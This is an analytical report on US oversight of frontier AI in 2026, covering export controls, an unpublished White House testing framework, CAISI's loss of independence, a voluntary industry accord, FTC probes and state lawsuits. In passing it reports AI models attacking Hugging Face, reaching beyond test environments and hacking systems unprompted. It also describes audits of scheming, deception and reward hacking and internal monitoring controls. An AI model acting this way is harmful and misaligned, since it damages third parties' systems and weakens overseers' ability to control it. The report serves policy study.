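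OpenAI could not have known that the controls would last 18 days. When Altman wrote to his staff on June 25, Anthropic's models had been offline for nearly two weeks with no date for their return, and Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". If OpenAI feared a 60-day order, the break-even chance falls to about 22%. Withdrawing a model that customers already rely on is also worse than launching late. If each day of a recall does twice as much harm as a day of delay, the break-even chance falls to about 11%. OpenAI has never said that it reasoned this way, but risks like these could have made a request with no penalty attached hard to refuse that week.

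A request can therefore get much the same result as an order while giving the company and the public fewer protections. The June 12 letter was secret and gave little reasoning, but it cited a statute, so lawyers, members of Congress and a customer could argue about whether the statute applied.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration created de facto licensing over the summer. It says the administration's steps together, though none alone, let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. It calls the order against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every later developer.

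Before Trump signed the June order, Adam Thierer of the right-leaning R Street Institute had called its voluntary nature a fiction. An article published by the institute describes the action against Anthropic as the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed, "applied with even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

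The critics object for different reasons. R Street thinks that export controls make no sense for an online service, because nationality is easy to hide and an American can forward the answers to a foreigner. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy, the lack of explicit authority from Congress and Trump's record of punishing opponents. It gives a hypothetical example in which officials quietly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and turn down the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has alleged that this happened, but nothing published in June or July would have prevented it.

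Some of the best evidence for the critics came from Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the path in the June order. He had thus publicly attached a consequence to staying out of a voluntary programme. GPT-5.6 was already on sale by then, so his remark can't explain why OpenAI agreed, but developers preparing later launches had reason to take it into account.

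The administration's defenders reply that the danger was real. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and Gold reported that OpenAI shared that assessment. An unnamed official told Politico that companies can't tell everyone their product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay away. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* reprinted the remark.

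This is a good argument for giving officials some power over such launches, and Anthropic says they should have it, under a transparent process set out in law. It is a weaker defence of what happened in June. The June order amounted to a licence requirement even if it protected the public, and the security case for it depended on a technical finding that the company disputed and the government did not publish.

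OpenAI may also have accepted the limits out of self-interest. It said it accepted them because they were "the strongest path to broader availability", and it wanted to help design a repeatable process for future models. It had been cooperating before Commerce acted against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole reason. Altman later called the process "very productive" and said that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

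His praise deserves some weight because he could have said less. But he had called the same arrangement bad news two weeks earlier, and he would need the goodwill of the same officials for his next model. The Center for American Progress considers it "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is very likely true, but it is still an inference about how much Anthropic's example mattered.

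The government's motives are just as uncertain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order against Anthropic, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, so some observers suspected that the order continued the Pentagon's feud with the company. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests instead that officials were worried about any model of this strength. Different departments may have had different motives.

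Anthropic needed an actual licence for 18 days, so "de facto" understates its case. OpenAI's case fits the definition for one model. Two companies and a single month are too little evidence to apply the label to the whole industry. The best evidence against doing so would be a developer that refused such a request, launched on schedule and faced no consequences. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic has come closest to refusing so far, and Commerce responded with the June 12 letter.

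## August to November 2026: an unpublished framework and the accountability of public agencies

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for a government review process with predictable steps. The testing framework that Trump's June order required could have provided one. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline, then decided not to publish it.

### Who wrote the framework and who has seen it

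The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* names no other company that commented on the draft before the deadline.

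Officials had good reason to consult these companies, since a voluntary process fails if the main developers stay out. Agencies consult industry on ordinary rules too, but they usually publish the draft so that a company's rivals and critics can respond. The General Services Administration published a draft of its AI contract clause the same summer.

On August 4, White House staff briefed invited companies on the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among the attendees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

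Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but a week later Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House had not announced any agreements. No signed text is public, and the framework was still unreleased on October 6, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

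CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. This is the best evidence that anyone has used the framework. Companies do not have to disclose that they took part or what the testers found, so officials may have reviewed other models without the public knowing.

### What the framework reportedly covers

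People briefed on the framework have described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

The published order defines covered models by their advanced cyber capabilities. The reported definition may be broader, because a national security risk could include help with biological weapons, but it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that has read only the order could therefore be wrong about whether the review applies to its model.

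The framework reportedly adds that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them. This spares their developers a review, but officials get no early look at models that nobody can recall after release. Nolan points out that the exclusion covers the Chinese open models that most worry US officials, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These developers were unlikely to join a voluntary American process anyway.

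Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the launch version. That makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but it leaves less time to fix flaws. During the review, which could last up to 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

"Employees" would also have limited access to the models during that time, but Axios doesn't specify whose employees. Nolan takes the word to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, taking part could burden developers far more than the order suggests, because they use unreleased models in their own research and could lose up to a month of that work. If it means government employees, the limit is an ordinary precaution against leaks and barely affects the developer. A company needs to know which meaning is correct before it can decide whether to join.

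### The case for publishing it

The White House has not fully explained in public why it is keeping the framework private. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which broke the news, and did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. An unnamed official came closest to giving a reason, saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official thereby acknowledged that at least some of the material is not classified. The June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework.

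Companies that weren't invited to the briefing objected first. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that these companies may stay out of the review because they don't know enough about it. The secrecy looked stranger because officials had told the invited companies that they would promote the framework at a public event later in August.

Smaller laboratories and open-model developers also fear losing sales, because customers may come to treat review as a mark of government approval and prefer the closed models that have been through it. Nolan reports that some companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Other open-model developers may benefit from the exclusion because they face fewer obstacles.

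People with very different views on regulation wanted the text released. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules, called it a rulebook for protecting the public and argued that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, expected the process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

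Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3, the day before the briefing. They argued that customers might switch to Chinese models if they thought a "black-box" process could suddenly shut down American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

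Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal were more worried about industry influence. 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of their October letter. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that the cyber office's May plan had been compulsory. It would have given the government 60 days to evaluate a model, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and let officials block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The senators said officials made the plan voluntary and narrower after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

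The companies' objections to a 135-day wait were neither surprising nor improper, and officials may have found them convincing. The senators asked for the successive drafts, records of meetings with companies, and a 31-item questionnaire that the cyber office had reportedly sent to industry, along with the answers. Those documents would help outsiders judge whether the companies changed officials' minds with evidence or simply influence.

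### CAISI loses its director and stops publishing

CAISI was losing control over its own work as the White House took charge of the new review. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, after four days in the job. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the position. Officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then suing the government.

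Before his removal, Burns had dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest by giving up his equity, though a director's links to a company that the agency tests are a reasonable concern. Some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute, NIST, was filling in.

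White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they completed the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The removal probably explains the broken link that Reuters found on May 11.

In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments, though it could continue testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction was meant to last while agencies put the June order into effect, but CAISI was still not publishing in November, three months after the agencies had finished the framework.

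The halt was partly a dispute over who was in charge. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing role and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross also disagreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead the response to powerful models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A national security memo issued the week before the halt became public mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

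In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA, summarising the report, added that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. In November two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

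Officials could make these changes without a vote in Congress because no statute gives CAISI a permanent legal footing. CAISI also has little money to resist pressure or hire replacements, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. UK AISI receives about £66 million a year, according to reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*.

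### Independence against influence

There is a serious argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the move was needed. In June, companies had been unsure whether Commerce or the White House was in charge. A tester could also have more influence if its findings reached decision-makers quickly than if it published reports they ignored. Some people who spoke to AP hoped that a higher profile would bring CAISI more money.

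Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. CAISI had shared findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the *Wall Street Journal* that security agencies were unlikely to do so.

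No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but without published assessments, outsiders are unlikely to notice if someone does. CAISI had given up its public reports by June but had not secured the extra money by November, when the AP reported that its budget was still $10 million.

OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen CAISI, which is some evidence against the idea that developers want weak testers. OpenAI may also prefer a civilian agency it knows to a security agency that could delay its launches. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to give CAISI enough money and expertise, and to ensure that it and the national laboratories could test models independently, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

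### The request to test in America first

In late September Politico reported that the cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The story cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said the White House wanted to make American systems secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

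Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to discuss the Politico story. The British government said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

The request probably explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI earlier that month. Anthropic had said at launch that only a set of American organisations could use the model. It had also said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. British officials had suspected American companies of turning protectionist, but the White House may have prompted the decision. Anthropic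 has not confirmed that.

The companies had a strong incentive to agree to the American request. Britain could not legally penalise a developer for withholding a model, so they risked little by agreeing. Refusing would have displeased the White House three months after the export order. Anthropic had a further reason to comply, because Lutnick had made its cooperation a condition for lifting the controls on its models.

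A reasonable argument for the American policy is that a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous if it leaks, and every additional government that holds it adds some risk. But Britain had tested models with American officials since 2024, and one of the findings it had shared with them came from a test it ran first. The official described America going first as the policy for every model, although nobody had published such a rule.

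Testing second could also leave UK AISI too little time for its most thorough tests, which take several weeks. If a developer has a model ready 45 days before launch and gives American testers the full 30, UK AISI would have 15 days, which is enough only for its standard tests.

The effect on British testing was mixed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the institute had missed testing Mythos 5.1 but had tested GPT-6 Astra. This is compatible with the request, which concerned the order of testing and did not ban British tests.

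On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Rozen's questions about it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest generation, but added that a country depending on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

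Narayan's caution seems right, because the White House made the request without a published rule and could do so again. It also remains unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the framework.

### Who decided, and who could object

The three main decisions of this period left the public with very little to examine.

| | Which models to review | Stopping CAISI's reports | Testing in America first |
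|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The NSA director designates models; officials from several offices review them | Officials including Cairncross | The Office of the National Cyber Director |
| On what standard | A classified threshold | None published | None published |
| With what public record | The June order and leaks about the framework | Press reports with unnamed sources | Press reports, partly confirmed by a British official |
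| Who could object | Developers taking part, in private | Members of Congress, by letter | The two companies, in private, and British ministers |

Dividing a review among several offices can make sense, since the Treasury understands the risk to banks and the NSA understands hacking, but it can leave unclear who must answer for the result. At the July hearing on the Anthropic order, the head of export controls said that the underlying analysis was CAISI's job, but CAISI was no longer allowed to publish assessments. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, a White House official said that the timing was entirely the company's choice.

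The lists of trusted partners raise the same problem. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that companies would need explicit government approval for their lists, while an unnamed official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. Both statements could be true if approving the first users doesn't count as approving a release. A hospital that wanted early access to protect its systems but didn't get it still wouldn't know whether to complain to the developer or the government.

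Warren and Blumenthal asked what the government does if a model fails its tests. The June order gives officials no power to stop a launch, but they could still make an informal request or use export controls. A developer can't estimate the risk of refusing such a request if it doesn't know what counts as failing.

### Secret questions and secret standards

Few critics of the framework dispute the need to keep the test questions secret. Secrecy stops developers from training their models for the test, and a published set of hacking tasks might help an attacker.

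Secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold. Officials could publish it without revealing the tests, and a developer that knew it could prepare for a review months ahead. They could publish a general description, such as "able to attack a defended corporate network without human help", and keep the exact scores classified. That would address much of the concern they might raise that a precise threshold would encourage developers to keep a model just below it, or would reveal to foreign governments which abilities the United States fears most. The order lets officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", so some companies may know it while their competitors don't.

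The government has the least reason to keep the framework's procedural rules secret. These should set out how the government protects a company's intellectual property, who may handle the model and what testers must keep confidential. Publishing most of these rules would not help an attacker hack a bank. Small developers could use them to decide whether to take part, and developers already in the review could point out when officials had broken them.

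Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, argued more broadly in the institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* that people can't judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who helped shape the process, because neither the framework nor the evaluations are public. Publishing the procedure wouldn't reveal who helped shape it unless officials also disclosed whom they had consulted. Checking the benchmarks without making them public would require an independent reviewer with a security clearance.

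### Congress

Members of Congress have questioned the agencies more than anyone else has, mostly in letters. Besides the August and October letters, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to the Treasury on September 28 about the secret testing and asked why the government had not announced an investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Officials can ignore such letters, and the framework was still secret a month after the early September deadline the five senators had set for an answer.

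Democrats will have stronger oversight tools when they take control of Congress in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes this as a new opportunity to set guardrails on AI. Committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas, and Congress sets CAISI's budget. The administration can still fight a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, and senior officials can insist on answering in a classified session.

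Responsibility for AI in Congress is also divided among several committees. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI to bring the work together, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". A select committee would help Congress oversee this framework, because the Treasury, Commerce, the NSA and the White House all have a part in it and normally answer to different committees.

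More oversight won't necessarily mean more openness. When Democrats last led the Senate, under Chuck Schumer, it held nine closed forums on AI and never released a comprehensive record. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls for public hearings this time, noting that even the commission on the September 11 attacks valued public hearings and an open record. Senators will need some closed sessions to discuss the benchmark, but they could publicly question officials about the procedure, CAISI's silence and the request about British testing.

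### Inspectors general, records requests and courts

Inspectors general audit programmes and investigate misconduct inside government departments. Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA each have one. An inspector general with a clearance could read the classified benchmark, check whether reviewers had treated two developers alike, and publish a summary without the sensitive details. But they mainly investigate whether officials followed the rules, which is difficult when the rules are vague. The president can also dismiss them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

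The move towards the White House makes officials harder to investigate, because the Executive Office of the President has no inspector general of its own. Commerce's inspector general could investigate if a CAISI official working at Commerce shelved a test result. If that official had moved to the White House and shelved the result on Cairncross's instructions, the inspector general could still examine Commerce's records but would have much less access to Cairncross.

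The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. Requesters would probably not get the benchmark, because the law exempts classified material. It also exempts companies' confidential business information and much of the internal discussion before a decision. The law does not cover records held only by the president's closest advisers.

The companies' edits to the framework may be easier to obtain. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat a department's exchanges with outside parties as internal when those parties were pursuing their own interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a direct interest in the framework they were editing. To withhold the edits, an agency might therefore have to rely on the exemption for business information, which would more likely cover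 trade secrets than a request for a shorter review.

Courts are less useful for challenging the framework itself. The June order gives companies no enforceable rights, and a developer that officials never briefed would struggle to show harm from a voluntary process it had not joined. British ministers had to use diplomacy to regain UK AISI's access.

A lawsuit for records avoids most of those problems, since the requester only has to show that an agency wrongly withheld them. But the lawsuit can easily take more than a year, and by then developers may have replaced every model that officials reviewed in the autumn of 2026.

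## September to December 2026: a White House accord and the accountability of developers

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, as Keith (2026) recounts in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. Two months later, the White House asked the companies for another set of promises.

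On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

### Four layers of control

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

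1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
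4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the accord, counted 308 words in the text and noted that it uses "should" throughout. The newsletter found no deadlines, penalties or named auditors. A developer that hired an auditor in 2029 for a two-week review could plausibly claim to have complied.

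The signatories are firmer at the end, where they call the controls critical and state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. They add that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they do not promise to support such a law.

All of the six companies except xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Eleven other signatories of those commitments, including Amazon and Microsoft, are not part of the new accord.

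| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Role of outside experts | Help test models before release | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Oversight inside the company | No board role | A checking team and a board committee |
| Models that hack systems unprompted | Not a separate promise | Named in the first layer |
| Sharing risk information with governments | Promised | Not in the four layers |
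| Public reports on models | Promised | Not in the four layers |
| Protecting model weights | Promised | Not in the four layers |
| Relation to later law | Apply until regulation covers the same issues | Apply whether or not a law follows |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord's main addition to the 2023 pledges is the auditor. An outside tester under the pledges might find out whether a model can write malware, while an auditor should find out whether the company would notice if the model used that malware during training. Sanger describes a stronger commitment to embed outside experts in the companies, with the power to blow the whistle. The third layer requires independent assessments, but does not require the assessors to work inside the company or publish anything.

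The board committee could also matter. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. A committee that heard directly from the security team could have intervened.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies would be "policing each other". "Morally binding" has no settled legal meaning. In practice, a company that breaks its word deserves blame but faces no fine or lawsuit under the accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* confirms that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

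Rival developers are poorly placed to police one another because they can't see inside each other's training runs and may have similar problems to hide. The president has more leverage. Seven months before he and Amodei signed the accord, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, so a signatory could reasonably fear consequences worse than embarrassment if it broke a promise. That fear gives the accord some force, but how much depends on the president's mood and priorities, and nobody can appeal to a published rule.

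Trump also said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of AI. As Duball noticed, he left out the FTC, the federal agency best placed to act when a company breaks a public promise.

### How deception law works

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (November 9 – 13, 2026)* summarises a recent case against Stream Auto Outlet, a New York car dealership group, that shows the steps in enforcement.

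1. The company makes a public claim. Stream Auto advertised low prices and the slogan "NO FEES. NO GAMES. JUST CARS."
2. Its conduct contradicts the claim. The FTC alleged that Stream Auto charged dealer fees and hid a required down payment in small print.
3. The contradiction is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, as the price of a car does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.
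4. The FTC obtains an order. Stream Auto's proposed settlement would forbid it to misrepresent prices and make it display the full price. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek a penalty for each later violation of the order.

Suppose the hypothetical developer advertises that an independent auditor checks its controls every year, then cancels the audit to save money. The FTC could easily prove that the developer made the claim and broke it, but would also have to show that the audit mattered to customers. The audit would probably matter to a bank choosing a model for sensitive work, but perhaps not to a student who wants help with an essay. If the FTC won, its order could require outside assessments for years, turning the developer's voluntary promise into a legal duty.

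The accord is a weaker basis for a case than that advertisement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the FTC could punish companies that fail to live up to the accord, but asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. An FTC lawyer would have a stronger case using a developer's more specific statements about how it carries out the accord.

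Deception law also doesn't cover some victims. Hugging Face's complaint would be that OpenAI's models attacked it, regardless of what OpenAI had told its customers. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices without showing that a company broke a promise, but the practice must cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

Voluntary commitments can also gain force through state law and the courts. Several states now penalise large developers for breaking their published safety frameworks. Cato suggests that courts could treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, which would help them tell a reckless company from an unlucky one. Courts could apply that standard even to a developer that never signed, but only after someone had suffered harm and sued.

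### The FTC investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30, the day after the signing, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The timing was probably a coincidence. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson began the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, which cites Reuters.

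On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each is more than 50 pages long, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. This request suits a deception case because the agency can compare a company's marketing claims with its incident records. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

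An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had issued the subpoenas but gave no details (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). By early December, no charge or settlement had become public.

The investigation has two apparent weaknesses. Many of the known incidents affected companies and government websites, so the FTC may struggle to show that consumers were harmed. Ferguson's position is also awkward because he co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new coordinating body, which announced in early October that companies must immediately report and fix incidents. When he makes a request in that role, the developer knows that he is also investigating its conduct. AI Central adds that he has described the leading developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, a remark they could cite as a sign of bias if he brought a case.

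### Lawsuits by states and campaigners

State officials have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. California sued in November, citing 80 incidents that its attorney general said showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

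The nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the broadest case on November 12. They asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they rely on California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems.

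Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms AI could cause. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement.

The remedy is a bigger problem, because to stop five companies from building new models, a judge would have to find that the development itself is unlawful, not just that some of it went wrong. Florida's request is narrower, since it concerns one company and would let development continue under outside oversight. The nonprofits also quote executives' warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. These show that the companies knew of a risk, but the recorded break-ins are much better evidence of harm.

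The accord could help either side in a lawsuit. A company can point to its new controls as proof that it is acting responsibly. The plaintiffs can reply that it called those controls critical to everyone's safety, and ask why they weren't already working in July.

The case has not yet restricted anyone. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* (Tom's Guide) noted the day after the filing that no order was in force, and no ruling had become public by early December. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (Hindustan Times). By then, OpenAI had told Florida that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

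### Why a careful company promises less

As under SB 53, a company can lower its legal risk under deception law by promising less. Suppose the hypothetical developer expects a public promise of yearly audits to bring in $3 million of extra business. It sees a 10% chance of missing an audit, which would lead to $50 million in legal costs and lost sales. The expected loss of $5 million exceeds the gain, so its lawyers would replace the promise with a sentence about valuing outside review. The developer might still carry out the same audits, but nobody could hold it to them.

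Critics also scrutinize specific promises long before regulators do. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that required the third level. It released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had defined the abilities that would trigger ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had also promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024. Its main list of changes did not mention dropping the promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

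Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, because a company learns a lot about testing in two years. The reporter could find the discrepancy only because the first promise was precise. If Anthropic had promised "appropriate preparation for future models", it would not have had to explain the change.

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. When the company announced its programme in November, it used the looser term "deep access", and critics immediately compared the two.

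### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the step as part of the company's own September commitments and also mentions its pledge under the accord. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

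The assessors at OpenAI have separate tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look at alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success. Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

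| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Apollo: six staff for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data, documents and staff agreed for each assessment |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; for Apollo, also material withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
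| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo speaks to approved staff and can suggest others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can object in public | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Delay | None reported | Time to fix problems before publication |
| Publication | No company veto over findings | Apollo: no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but special rules for what staff say |

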